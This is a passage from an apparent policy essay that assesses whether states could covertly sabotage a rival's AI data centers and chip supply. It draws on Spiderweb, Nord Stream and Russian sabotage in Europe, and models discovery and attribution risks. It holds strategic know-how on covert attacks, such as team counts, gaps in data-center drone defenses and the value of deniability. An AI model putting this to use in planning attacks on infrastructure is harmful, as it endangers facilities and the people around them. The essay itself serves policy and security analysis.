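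The model's author considers a Chinese strike on American compute almost infeasible, partly because China's military has limited ability to project power overseas. Launching weapons from inside the United States would avoid that problem, but China would still need to hit more targets than the United States would in an attack on China, because the United States has much more compute.

Most of the chip supply is also outside the United States. Teams in the United States cannot reach factories in Taiwan, so China would need a second operation there, in a place it might prefer to attack with missiles. Destroying TSMC's factories would also hurt China, because its AI companies use many of the chips made there. An attack from inside the United States could therefore reach the data centers but not most of the factories. In the model, losing the data centers causes little delay, less than losing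 the factories would.

The longest delays require the attacker to destroy new data centers every month. Ukraine took about 18 months to prepare Spiderweb. In that time, a program whose compute triples every year would grow to about five times as much compute, so a second operation of the same size would destroy a much smaller share of it than the first. Preparing several operations at once would shorten the gaps between attacks, but the attacker would have to commit the people and equipment before knowing whether the first attack had worked.

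This uncertainty also affects the choice of weapon. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that a state cannot be confident that smaller, covert attacks will be enough, so it has to try them to learn whether it needs stronger ones. If a missile strike does too little damage, the attacker can fire again while it has missiles left, but a state that has used up its hidden drones may find that it delayed the program by only three weeks and has no other attack ready.

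## The risk of discovery, before a first attack and after it

An attacker that strikes from inside a country avoids its air defenses but has to stay hidden from its police and security services. Air defenses can engage a cruise missile only during its flight, which lasts a few hours at most, while an attacker inside the country risks discovery for much longer. Spiderweb took Ukraine more than a year and a half, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine destroys 40 aircraft deep inside Russia ahead of peace talks*, and for part of that time Russian investigators could have found the operation's people and equipment.

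Losing a covert team to the police harms an attacker more than losing a missile to air defenses. Police who arrest one team may learn about the others, whereas shooting down one missile doesn't stop the rest of the salvo. The arrest may also come while the two countries are still at peace, which can leave the attacker in a serious crisis without having damaged anything.

### How the odds change with the number of teams

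Suppose an attacker sends teams to several sites, and police have a 10 percent chance of finding each team before the attack. The number of teams that survive depends mostly on what police learn from the first one they find. If finding one team exposes all the others, the attack can go ahead only if every team stays hidden. The probability of that is 0.9ⁿ for n teams, or 59 percent for five teams and 4 percent for thirty.

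| What one find leads to | With five teams | With thirty teams |
|---|---|---|
| Police find every other team | 59% chance that all five stay hidden | 4% chance that all thirty stay hidden |
| Police have a one-in-five chance of finding each other team | About 4 survive on average | About 15 survive on average |
| Police find nobody else | 4.5 survive on average | 27 survive on average |

The middle row ignores any further finds that the second round of arrests might produce, so it is slightly generous to the attacker.

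A missile force resembles the last row. If defenses shoot down 10 percent of thirty missiles, 27 arrive on average, and the owner can fire more at the targets it missed. An attacker from inside the country can't count on either. Delaying an AI program by years would probably mean hitting several dozen sites. If the discovery of one team exposes all the others, thirty teams have an even chance of staying hidden only if each team's risk of discovery is about 2.3 percent. With five teams, a risk of 13 percent each would give the same odds.

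Some investigations of a single incident have reached well beyond it. An inquiry into parcels that exploded in 2024 led to a network of saboteurs with links to Russia and to another 6 kilograms of explosives, according to Britské listy's *Ruská federace plánovala odpálit letadla, která měla letět z Evropy* (2025). Romanian investigators looking into a fire next to a defense plant in Brașov in September 2026 identified three suspects, whom police arrested in Germany and Poland, the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az reports. Prosecutors say the three were planning attacks on other sites in Romania and elsewhere in the European Union. In both cases an attack had already given the police physical evidence to start from, and a discovery before any attack might give them less.

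### Why one success proves little

Spiderweb involved too few trucks to show that the risk of discovery is low. Ukraine sent five, and as far as anyone has reported, Russian police found none of them in time, if the truck that burned on its way to Ukrainka counts as undiscovered. If police had a 45 percent chance of finding each truck, all five would still have stayed hidden about 5 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result is therefore consistent with any risk from zero to 45 percent per truck. Ruling out a risk of 10 percent or more would take 29 undiscovered trucks in a row.

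Even this calculation wrongly treats the five trucks as separate tests. One organization prepared them all for the same day, so whatever kept one hidden probably helped hide the others, and one informer might have given away the whole operation. It may be fairer to count Spiderweb as a single success, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a discovery risk as high as 95 percent.

The five trucks also leave out earlier attempts that may have failed. In May 2023 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, said it had stopped Ukrainian drones from attacking A-50 radar planes at an airfield in the Ivanovo region, according to The Kyiv Independent's *FSB claims it prevented Ukrainian drone strike on military airfield* (2023). Spiderweb's drones hit two A-50s there two years later, so if the FSB's account is true, Ukraine succeeded against that base on its second try.

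Ukraine's risk of discovery may have been quite low, given how little attention Russia paid to its distant bases, so its success was not necessarily luck. But another state planning a similar attack cannot tell from Spiderweb whether its own odds would be good or terrible.

### Plots that Russia says it stopped

Russia announces many foiled plots, but its total for 2025 is weak evidence about serious ones. The FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, said that the country had foiled 374 terrorism-related crimes by early December, including 273 attacks, according to the state news agency TASS (2025). *Behind the lines* (2025), by ACLED, which tracks political violence, explains that Russia has prosecuted sabotage under its terrorism laws since late 2022, so the figure may include lesser crimes such as trying to set fire to a cash machine. ACLED has recorded more than 1,200 acts of sabotage in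 Russia and Ukraine, including foiled ones, but most of its reports from Ukrainian sources repeat police and security service announcements.

The FSB made three claims in July 2026 that bear more directly on Spiderweb. On July 9 it said it had prevented a series of sabotage and drone attacks, but it named neither the facilities nor the people Ukraine had supposedly meant to kill, according to Meduza's *FSB says it thwarted unprecedented terrorist attacks targeting military personnel* (2026). A day later it described a plan to attack an airfield in Rostov with 13 drones. It said the Russian whom Ukraine had hired for the job took a 20 percent advance and then reported the plan himself, according to Meduza's *FSB says Ukraine’s military intelligence planned drone attack on Russian military airfield* (2026).

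On July 13 the FSB said it had stopped attacks on two air bases, Shagol in the Urals and Ukrainka in the Far East, and had detained the people responsible. Reuters' *Russia's FSB says it foiled Ukrainian attack on air bases* notes the resemblance to the 2025 Spiderweb operation. According to Russian state media, in Sputnik's *FSB Prevents Massive Ukrainian FPV Drone Attack on Russian Airfields* (2026), the FSB had advance information and monitored every stage of the plot, which involved 24 drones. If that is true, this is the best evidence so far on whether anyone can repeat Spiderweb, and it supports the first row of the table. Ukraine would have lost two teams, at bases thousands of kilometers apart, to the same investigation.

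There are good reasons to be cautious about Russian claims of foiled plots, though. Spiderweb humiliated the Russian security services, which gave them a strong incentive to show that it could not happen again. The FSB also often makes claims that nobody can check. When it reported a foiled bombing in December 2024, it did not name the supposed targets, an officer and a war blogger, and Ukrainian military intelligence could not be reached for comment, according to The Irish Times' *Russia claims it stopped plot by Ukraine to kill high-ranking officer* (2024). UA.News' *Two men were detained in Moscow*, on an alleged drone plot from October 2026, adds that the FSB in occupied Crimea has staged the "detention" of people it had already held for months. In videos from August and September, the people supposedly being detained wear winter coats in 30-degree heat. UA.News is Ukrainian and not neutral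 in the war, but the coats are hard to explain if the arrests were recent.

Ukraine very probably tries to attack Russian bases from inside Russia, and the FSB very probably catches some of the teams. But the FSB's announcements cannot be used to calculate a discovery rate, because outsiders do not know how many of the announced plots were real or how many operations the agency missed.

### Plots in Europe

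European records are more open. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, counts 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026. An earlier edition, which ran to July 2025, counted 110. Perpetrators carried out 89 of those and authorities foiled 21, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*.

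That is a discovery rate of 19 percent, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a drone operation. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Hybrid War on Europe Runs on Criminals*, citing the same study, reports that the true number of disrupted plots could be much higher because intelligence services keep many of them secret. Unsolved cases, however, could mean that the true rate is lower. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the people behind them. Many incidents were also trivial, such as graffiti and stickers, which take little preparation. About 95 percent of the known perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and most did it for money. Professionals might be harder to catch, but an operation that needs dozens of people over a year and a half gives police more to find than one arsonist does.

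Police made some arrests well before any attack could begin. Romania announced in September 2026 that it had detained a Russian citizen whom its intelligence service had watched since February, because he was photographing and filming military bases and important infrastructure, according to 444's *A román titkosszolgálat lefülelt egy orosz állampolgár által tervezett szabotázsakciót* (2026). Two years earlier it had arrested a Colombian who, prosecutors said, had surveyed targets at the direction of someone in Russia and planned to destroy them, as Euromaidan Press' *Romania thwarts suspected Russian-directed sabotage attempt* (2024) reports. In June 2026 Serbia stopped two people at the Hungarian border after a tip from German intelligence and other agencies. The two reportedly had an explosive device meant for a defense site in Germany, according to The Insider's *Serbia detains “disposable”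 Russian agents suspected of planning explosion*.

The attempted attack at Leipzig/Halle airport shows that a well-funded security service can still miss an operation when its country knows it is a target and the service has the name of a participant. On August 4, 2026, a drone carrying explosives reached a Ukrainian cargo plane at the airport, and investigators believe that only a faulty detonator prevented an explosion. The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* reports that German agencies knew of one suspect's possible ties to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, when he entered the country, but did not put him under surveillance. A senior official said the agencies had limited resources and did not expect him to be preparing an imminent attack, according to Adevărul's *Un rus și un bielorus, principalii suspecți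 în atacul cu drone*.

These cases suggest that a discovery risk of 10 percent per team is plausible as a rough estimate, but they do not support a more exact figure.

### A find in peacetime

Nobody died at Leipzig and no aircraft burned, but Germany treated the drone as a Russian attack. On September 1 it closed Russia's consulate general in Bonn and its cultural center in Berlin. Russia closed Germany's consulate general in St. Petersburg and the Goethe-Institut cultural centers. UNN's *In Germany, one of the suspects in the sabotage at Leipzig Airport* reports that Germany also moved to expel more than 150 Russian diplomats and family members. Moscow denied any part in the drone incident.

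The better the relations between two countries, the more they would have to lose if one found the other's armed drones hidden on its territory. Drones that could still be launched might also cause more alarm than one that had already failed in an attack. If the FBI discovered armed drones near a data center in Texas, the government would have to ask how many more there were and when they would take off.

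The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most famous crisis over weapons placed in advance. The United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba while crews were still preparing them, and the two countries came close to war although neither had meant to start one. Small drones are far less dangerous than nuclear missiles, but they would be hidden on the victim's own soil, whereas the missiles were in Cuba with its government's consent.

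Discovery doesn't always produce a crisis of that kind. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* recalls that American agencies have publicly concluded that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, were positioning themselves in US infrastructure networks so that they could cause disruption in a major crisis or conflict. The discovery did not lead to fighting. Governments may be more tolerant of hackers in a network than of explosives, which are hard to explain innocently. Spies also want access to networks, so a victim can tell itself that the intruder was only gathering information.

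The first find also puts pressure on the attacker to use whatever it has left. Suppose it has thirty hidden teams, police find one, and a nationwide search would uncover half of the rest within a month. The attacker can strike now with 29 teams or wait and have about 15. A government that had placed the weapons only as a precaution might have to choose between starting a conflict it didn't want and losing most of them. The defender can work this out too, and may treat the first find as a warning of an attack within days. A missile force at home creates less of this pressure, because the enemy usually knows roughly where it is and still can't remove it without attacking.

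A cautious government might give up the remaining teams, since losing a few hundred drones is much less damaging than a war. The pressure to use them would be strongest if an attack was already close. An accidental find is also most likely to look like the start of an attack during such a crisis, and the weapon might not belong to the rival. In 2024 the FBI stopped an American extremist who had planned to attack an electrical substation in Tennessee with a drone carrying explosives, according to *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026). A similar discovery during a standoff with China could do harm before investigators had worked out whose drone it was.

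### Suspicion of ordinary trade

Once a hidden weapon is found, any truck or warehouse could contain another, though most do not. Suppose inspectors screen a million trucks, five of which carry weapons, with a method that never misses a weapon and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other trucks. They would stop about 1,000 harmless trucks to find the five. Real inspections are less accurate, and a large country has far more than a million truck journeys a year.

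Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes searching every container that enters Rotterdam, Hamburg or Los Angeles for drones as unfeasible. Governments are therefore likely to concentrate on particular routes, companies or nationalities. For example, the FSB has claimed that one weapons shipment reached the Moscow region from Slovakia through Poland and Belarus, according to Jordan News' *Russian Security*. Even if that claim is true, many other shipments on the same route carried no weapons, and their owners will face delays and questions.

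The suspicion extends to people and property. Germany tightened border checks on Russian citizens after Leipzig, and EU governments planned to discuss limits on tourist visas for them, the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua reported. In 2025 Finland banned Russians from buying land near sensitive military areas, and US officials have worried for years about Chinese purchases near American bases. Because the United States and China trade so much, such suspicion could be among the more damaging effects of a discovery. It would also hurt the would-be attacker's economy, even if that country never ordered an attack.

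### Weapons for immediate use and weapons left for years

The risk of discovery rises with time much as it does with numbers. The next table uses an invented 1 percent chance each month that police will find any one hidden cache. Real rates would vary, but any steady risk adds up in a similar way.

| Time in place | One cache still hidden | All five caches still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% | 95% |
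| 18 months | 83% | 40% |
| 5 years | 55% | 5% |
| 10 years | 30% | 0.2% |

An attacker that places five caches would probably succeed if it used them within a month, but if it left them for five years in case a rival's AI project became threatening, at least one would almost certainly be discovered before the attack.

If finding one cache doesn't lead to the others, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least one of the five is still there after five years. The attacker would keep some ability to strike, but it would also have faced an average of more than two discoveries, each with its own diplomatic crisis. A single surviving cache could do little to a program spread over dozens of sites.

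The owner of a hidden weapon can't easily know whether it is still secret. Romania watched its suspect for about seven months before announcing his arrest, and the FSB says it followed the plot against Shagol and Ukrainka from stage to stage. A government could believe for years that it had an attack ready in a rival country while the rival's police were watching the weapons. It would find out only when it ordered the attack. A missile crew can inspect its weapon, replace old parts and fire a test round from the same stock, but none of this is simple with a weapon hidden in another country.

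Buried equipment can also remain in place after relations between the countries have changed. Weapons placed during a confrontation could be discovered during a summit five years later, under leaders who may never have heard of them. If the weapons are meant to deter a rival, the rival has to suspect that they exist, but any hint of them gives its police a reason to search.

Ukraine and Israel were already in open conflict with their targets and could choose when to attack, so their successes are weak evidence about weapons left in a country at peace.

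### What Russia changed after Spiderweb

Russia's most visible response was to move its bombers. It gathered most of its Tu-95s at Ukrainka, so the move was mainly a concentration, although people often call it dispersal. Distance is a good defense against drones flying from Ukraine but a weaker one against an attack from inside Russia, as the raid on Belaya had just shown. If the FSB's claim of July 2026 is true, Ukraine targeted the bombers at Ukrainka about a year after they arrived. The move still gave them some protection, since Ukrainka is near the Chinese border and far from any territory Ukraine controls, but every Russian bomber raid now involves long flights and extra engine wear.

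Checks on trucks are harder to assess. Chatham House mentions unverified videos of long lines of trucks waiting for inspection after the attack. It is unclear whether Russia kept up the checks. For a country that moves much of its freight by road, they would be a daily burden, and their benefit would be visible only on the rare day when an inspector found something.

In late August 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, reports that the new rules also affect data centers, especially those that serve government agencies, banks and major service providers. Russia had 181 data centers in February, mostly around Moscow and St. Petersburg. Some operators had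 begun strengthening defenses around their outdoor equipment, and the head of one hosting company expected capital spending to rise significantly and customers to eventually pay for the increase.

Ukrainian drones hit the first of the three Yandex sites about six weeks after the decree. That was too soon for the decree to have changed much, and these were heavy drones flown in from outside Russia. But Russia's experience with simpler defenses, such as nets, metal barriers and smoke screens, is not encouraging. The oil company Rosneft conceded in a leaked document that such measures could not guarantee a facility's safety from explosions or debris.

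Some Russian companies had considered moving data east of the Urals as early as 2023. Like the bombers' move to Ukrainka, this would help much more against drones launched from Ukraine than against a team already in the country.

### Who may stop a drone at an American data center

Unlike data centers in Russia, which is at war, American data centers face legal limits on stopping drones. The Federal Aviation Administration classes drones as aircraft, so a company cannot simply shoot one down over its own property. Flashpoint's *Data Center Physical Security* states that most data centers lack the equipment, the training or the legal authorization to stop one. Flashpoint sells security services and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but others describe the law in similar terms. Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026) states that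 data center owners may not install surface-to-air missiles. It also describes a drone attack on a site in the United States as extremely unlikely, though possible.

Government agencies have more room to act. DroneShield, which makes counter-drone equipment, cites recent defense legislation in *Why CUAS Infrastructure Protection Is More Important Than Ever* that gives public safety agencies some authority against drones. Authority alone won't help an officer without equipment or training. Police1 argues that local police would be the first to arrive at a data center in trouble. They might not know what the building is for until they get there. Police1 also argues that a company's own security arrangements don't show whether the local department has the people, training, equipment or information to respond.

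Finding a team while it is still preparing an attack is more useful than security at the gate, but it is a job for counterintelligence, and companies have no means of doing it. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that technology companies employ some analysts but do not have an $80 billion intelligence community. Leipzig shows that even governments with large agencies must choose which threats to pursue.

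Money is a smaller obstacle to protecting data centers than authority. Companies that sell the defenses say that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers for a smaller facility cost $5 million to $20 million, and that counter-drone systems cost from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the low millions. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion or more. Even if a campus that size needed ten times as much protection, the cost of roughly $250 million would add only half a percent to the bill. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends spending an extra $2 billion on cyber and physical defenses by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion more for computing, and recommends that the federal government set minimum security standards for data centers.

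Spreading capacity over more sites would cost far more. Stein, an investor, argues that companies should weigh the savings from concentration against the cost of a catastrophic disruption, and that smaller, scattered sites might be cheaper over their lifetimes. He may be right about power plants and refineries, but the financial case looks weaker for AI data centers. A small charge ruins about as much equipment at a small site as at a large one, so splitting a campus mainly reduces the time that undamaged equipment stands idle after an attack.

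Suppose a $50 billion campus has a useful life of five years, so each idle month wastes about $830 million. If the owner had instead built five separate sites and an attack closed one of them for a month, the waste would be about $170 million, or roughly $670 million less. But if the five sites cost just 5 percent more to build, the owner would have spent an extra $2.5 billion, and would lose money even if the attack were certain. A government in an AI race might reasonably pay anyway, because it cares more about the lost month than the lost money, but a company probably won't unless it is forced to.

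### Whether surprise can be repeated

Small acts of sabotage can go on for years. Russian sabotage in Europe rose 16 percent in the year to September 2026 despite the arrests, according to a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that Holton reports for Reuters in *Russian sabotage attacks in Europe up 16%, IISS says*. Arson and the use of explosives roughly doubled, according to Fakti.bg's *Russian sabotage in Europe up 16% in a year*. Handlers who pay strangers to start fires lose little when police catch one of them, and the institute thinks arrests remove the recruits but are very unlikely to deter the services that direct them.

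ACLED finds that major acts of sabotage are rare on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that both countries quickly repair the damage from routine ones. Repeated attacks on a valuable fixed target can also cause less disruption each time, as happened with the Crimean bridge. Ukraine damaged it with a truck bomb in October 2022, and repairs lasted until the middle of 2023. Naval drones then struck the bridge and left it only partly usable until October 2023. An underwater explosion in June 2025 closed it for a few hours. Better protection is one possible explanation for the decline, but the three attacks also differed in size and method.

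A warned defender can make a second large attack unlikely by getting only modestly better at finding teams. If each team in Spiderweb had a 10 percent risk of discovery, and each team in a similar later attack had a 20 percent risk, the chance of keeping five teams all hidden would fall from 59 to 33 percent. The chance of doing so in both attacks would be about 19 percent. With thirty teams, the chance of keeping them all hidden in the second attack would be roughly one in 800.

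Vigilance wears off over time. Inspections are expensive, agencies move on to other threats, and a guard who has checked trucks for five years without finding anything checks them less carefully. A patient attacker might therefore regain the advantage of surprise. But waiting helps little against an AI program whose compute is growing quickly.

An attacker could instead avoid facing a warned defender by striking every site on the same day. At Spiderweb's rate of success, disabling thirty sites would take about 75 teams. If each team had a 10 percent risk of discovery before the attack, and the discovery of one exposed the rest, the chance of all 75 staying hidden would be about one in 2,700.

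## Whether the attacker could deny it, and whether it would want to

Operation Spiderweb is evidence that a state can hide its preparations for an attack from inside another country, but not that it can deny the attack afterwards, because Ukraine never tried to. The SBU claimed the attack the same day. In an address that evening, Zelenskyy praised it and said that its organizers had worked right next to a regional FSB headquarters.

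Ukraine also had little reason to stay silent. Russia was already at war with it and would have blamed it anyway, and the publicity embarrassed Moscow on the eve of peace talks. A state at peace with its target would have much more to lose by taking the credit. For such a state, deniability is the main advantage that an attack from inside might have over a missile. The argument for it has three premises:

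1. The sponsor can stay unidentified.
2. Doubt about who was responsible will keep the victim from retaliating.
3. The attack still serves its purpose when nobody knows who ordered it.

All three have to be true of the same attack, which is harder than it sounds, because what helps with one can hurt another.

### Four years of suspects for Nord Stream

The sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines is a good test of whether a sponsor can stay hidden. On September 26, 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four pipes that run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. The attack resembled sabotage from inside a country because a small team placed explosives in advance on a valuable fixed target and the sponsor did not claim responsibility. However, the explosions happened off the Danish island of Bornholm, outside any country's territory.

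According to DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*, Western suspicion after the Nord Stream explosions first fell on Moscow, though governments did not accuse it directly, and Vladimir Putin blamed the "Anglo-Saxons", meaning the United States and Britain. Reporter.gr's *Η δίκη για το Nord Stream* describes an early theory that Russia, which had already stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1, wanted to avoid paying compensation for the stoppage. German investigators eventually focused on a rented yacht, the Andromeda, and a crew of seven from Ukraine.

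| Date | What happened | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sweden and Denmark close their investigations | 17 months |
| August 2025 | Italian police arrest Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian officer | 35 months |
| December 2025 | Germany's highest criminal court finds that a foreign state very probably ordered the attack | 38 months |
| July 2026 | German prosecutors charge Kuznietsov and blame Ukrainian state authorities | 45 months |
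| October 2026 | His trial opens in Hamburg | 4 years |
| June 2027 | Last planned sitting | Nearly 5 years |

The trial was still hearing witnesses in early December 2026. It had reached the twelfth of more than 40 planned sittings, according to the Russian news agency Prime.

The court decision of December 2025 shows how investigators can infer a sponsor that has admitted nothing. In BGH's *StB 60/25* (2025), a ruling on whether Kuznietsov should stay in custody, the Federal Court of Justice reasoned that the military explosives, the false identity papers and the crew's skill all suggested a state, and that the evident aim of cutting off Russian gas was mainly political. Militarnyi's *German Court Says Ukraine Linked to Nord Stream Explosions* reports that the court held Ukraine responsible, but the phrase it quotes refers only to a foreign state. Militarnyi inferred that the state was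 Ukraine, which is understandable because the accused was a Ukrainian officer.

The following summer, prosecutors said more directly that Kuznietsov and his six accomplices, also military personnel, had acted "on the orders of state authorities in Ukraine" (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). Kuznietsov denies involvement, and his lawyers say that the evidence is still only circumstantial after four years. Ukraine's prosecutor general also denied his country's involvement and proposed a joint investigation with Germany (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*).

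If the prosecutors are right, the sponsor avoided a formal public accusation for almost four years. That would be more than long enough for an attacker who wanted to delay an AI program by six months. But governments, unlike courts, can act on evidence they can't present in public. The Washington Post reported in June 2023 that, three months before the explosions, a European intelligence service had warned the CIA of a Ukrainian plan to attack the pipelines. A president deciding how to respond to an attack would rely on intelligence like that rather than wait for a verdict.

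It may also be unclear who within a government sponsored an attack. According to Babel's *“Nord Stream” sabotage*, the Wall Street Journal has reported that Zelenskyy approved the Nord Stream plan and then ordered it cancelled, and that his top general, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, went ahead anyway. If that is true, a president's denial could be partly honest and still not clear his government, though few victims would accept such an explanation from a rival.

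### What denial costs the people who carried it out

A sponsor that denies an attack cannot easily protect its own agents. An Italian court approved Kuznietsov's extradition in November 2025 and rejected his claim to a soldier's immunity, partly because no Ukrainian authority had officially recognized the sabotage as a military operation, according to Bulin's *“Nord Stream” sabotage — details of court decision*. Ukraine's human rights commissioner had written to the court that Kuznietsov was serving in the armed forces at the time, but did not say that they had sent him.

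An agent in that position has a reason to contradict the sponsor. According to the BGH, Kuznietsov's defense disputed the evidence but also argued that a state had obviously carried out the attack, which might have given him immunity. The BGH agreed that a state was probably behind it but rejected immunity. At his trial, his lawyers argued that the court could not convict him because he was still on active duty and Ukrainian secrecy law kept him from speaking. The judges refused to end the case, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026). Neither argument admits that he took part, but both draw attention to the government that denies any role.

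The risk to the sponsor lasts as long as its agents can travel. Italian police arrested Kuznietsov during a family holiday on the Adriatic, according to finanzen.ch's *Nord Stream AG vom Strafprozess um Anschlag ausgeschlossen* (2026). A second suspect, Volodymyr Zhuravliov, went free in Poland in October 2025, but Croatia detained him the following August, according to Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage*. Drones reduce the number of people near the target, but somebody still has to bring the drones into the country.

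### An AI program has fewer suspects

Various theories blamed the Nord Stream sabotage on Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Britain or Poland, partly because so many governments had disliked the pipelines. An attack on a leading American AI program would have far fewer plausible suspects. China and Russia have the most obvious motives, and few other states could both organize such an attack and gain much from it. If the target were Chinese, most people would suspect the United States first.

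Evidence that a state was responsible wouldn't necessarily show which one. Suppose American officials initially put the chance that China was responsible at 60 percent, Russia at 25 percent and anyone else, including domestic extremists, at 15 percent. Investigators then find signs of professional work that are ten times as likely if China or Russia was behind the attack as if someone else was. The chance that it was someone else falls to about 2 percent, but China's share rises only to 69 percent and Russia's to 29 percent. Washington would be almost sure that a rival state had attacked it, but would still have about a three in ten chance of being wrong if it blamed Beijing.

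A sponsor might find that much doubt useful. But unlike the sponsor of the Nord Stream sabotage, it would be under heavy suspicion from the first day, and one intercepted message could prove its involvement.

Larger attacks are also harder to deny. If each team had an independent 5 percent chance of leaving evidence that publicly identified the sponsor, the sponsor would have a 77 percent chance of staying unidentified with five teams and a 21 percent chance with thirty. A long delay to an AI program would probably require attacks on dozens of sites, so the attacks that are easiest to deny are also the least likely to cause one.

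### Why a victim might look away

A sponsor may escape retaliation even if the victim knows who it is. *Secret Wars* (2018), by the political scientist Austin Carson, argues that governments that detect a rival's covert intervention in a war often keep quiet about it because both sides may fear a bigger war. Exposure humiliates the victim's leaders and strengthens hawks who demand a response. Silence lets those leaders hold back without appearing weak. The victim can also take the intervening state's secrecy as a sign of restraint, because a government that wanted an all-out fight would have less reason to hide its role.

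The Korean War is one of Carson's main cases. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over North Korea in planes without Soviet markings, and each government helped the other keep this secret without any agreement to do so. American intelligence knew about the Soviet pilots, but Washington didn't tell the public because admitting that the two nuclear powers were shooting at each other could have led to demands for war with the Soviet Union. Moscow kept its pilots away from areas where the other side might capture them.

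In *Grey is the new black* (2018), Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue that plausible deniability was often a myth, because many famous covert operations were open secrets even at the time. States still denied them, and Cormac and Aldrich think this "implausible deniability" has its uses. It can intimidate an opponent who knows who is responsible, while the lack of a formal admission makes a formal response more awkward. Russia's use of soldiers without insignia to seize Crimea in 2014 is the usual example. Zelenskyy's response to the strikes on Yandex was a milder version, since he neither claimed them nor left much doubt about who was behind them.

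The two accounts differ on who must not know about the covert action. In Korea, the public did not know, which let leaders hold back, whereas in Crimea the public could see what was happening. Implausible deniability can still give a cautious government an excuse for inaction, but it does not protect the government's leaders from voters who want them to act.

### Silence when a data center burns

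A large AI campus could not burn unnoticed. Outside groups monitor the biggest sites by satellite, customers would notice an outage, and a listed company would have to tell its shareholders about a serious loss. Congress would want an explanation. But a government could still keep quiet about who was responsible, which is what matters for Carson's argument. Gas from Nord Stream bubbled to the surface of the Baltic in plain view, but Sweden closed its investigation for lack of jurisdiction and Denmark closed its own soon afterwards, leaving the question of blame to Germany.

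Poland went further and openly opposed holding anyone responsible. Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that extraditing a suspect to Germany was not in Poland's interest, and that Europe's real problem was the construction of Nord Stream 2. In a paper published by the Bundestag (2026), members of Germany's parliament complained that he had said so before the Polish court ruled. According to Reporter.gr, Poland's National Security Bureau considered it a vital national interest that the alleged perpetrators not be held to account.

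Germany's response is more telling because it was a victim. Before the war, about half of its annual gas supply came through Nord Stream 1. Yet in July 2026, when its prosecutors blamed Ukrainian state authorities, Germany was still one of Ukraine's biggest military backers. By contrast, it closed a Russian consulate within four weeks of the failed drone attack at Leipzig, long before any trial. The evidence differed between the two cases, but so did Germany's relationship with the suspected state. The Nord Stream case suggests that a victim will overlook a great deal from a partner it wants to keep, but it is much weaker evidence of what the United States would overlook from China.

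The German case also shows that a government can't always keep quiet about who carried out an attack. Prosecutors there brought charges even though the case was awkward for the government. In the United States, the FBI, local police, Congress, the damaged company and its insurers would all have their own reasons to find out who was responsible, and some of them would talk to reporters.

Deniability also depends on the method of attack. A single fire could pass as an accident for a while, but a swarm of drones could not, as the first hours of Spiderweb showed, and witnesses would probably film it. A victim that wanted to call the damage an accident could do so only if the attacker had chosen a method that looks like one.

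Countries sometimes also stay silent about air strikes launched from outside. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that Israel and the United States believed was a nuclear reactor. Israel did not admit to the strike until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Assad denied that there had been a reactor, and Syria cleared the site. Silence worked because the building was remote and Syria had its own secret to protect. An American company whose campus had burned down would have no such secret, and it would want help paying to rebuild.

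A victim may also give up in advance the option of staying silent about an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggest that the United States could commit itself to massive retaliation for sabotage of its AI projects. A president who had publicly made that promise would find it hard to describe a later fire at one of those projects as unexplained.

### A secret attack can delay a rival but not warn it

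A sponsor that only wants to slow a rival down doesn't need to be identified, because ruined chips can't train a model no matter who ruined them. But deterrence works by changing the rival's decisions, and a threat does that only if the rival believes it will be attacked if it crosses a line and won't be if it holds back.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that somebody will sabotage its main campus this year, whatever it does. That risk makes the project more expensive, but it gives the developer no reason to hold back and may give it a reason to hurry. If the developer instead thinks the chance is 60 percent if it hands its research over to AI systems and 10 percent if it doesn't, it has a reason not to hand the research over. To believe that the risk depends on this choice, the developer has to know what provokes the attacks. Either somebody tells it, or it works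 this out from a pattern across several attacks.

Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution among seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and they find it missing from MAIM. They are mainly concerned with attacks by AI systems, which could imitate another country's methods or have no clear operator. Their point applies less strongly to physical sabotage, which leaves wreckage, witnesses and sometimes prisoners. They also worry that Washington would take Chinese threats for bluffs. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. An anonymous attack would not help repair that reputation unless Washington attributed it to Beijing.

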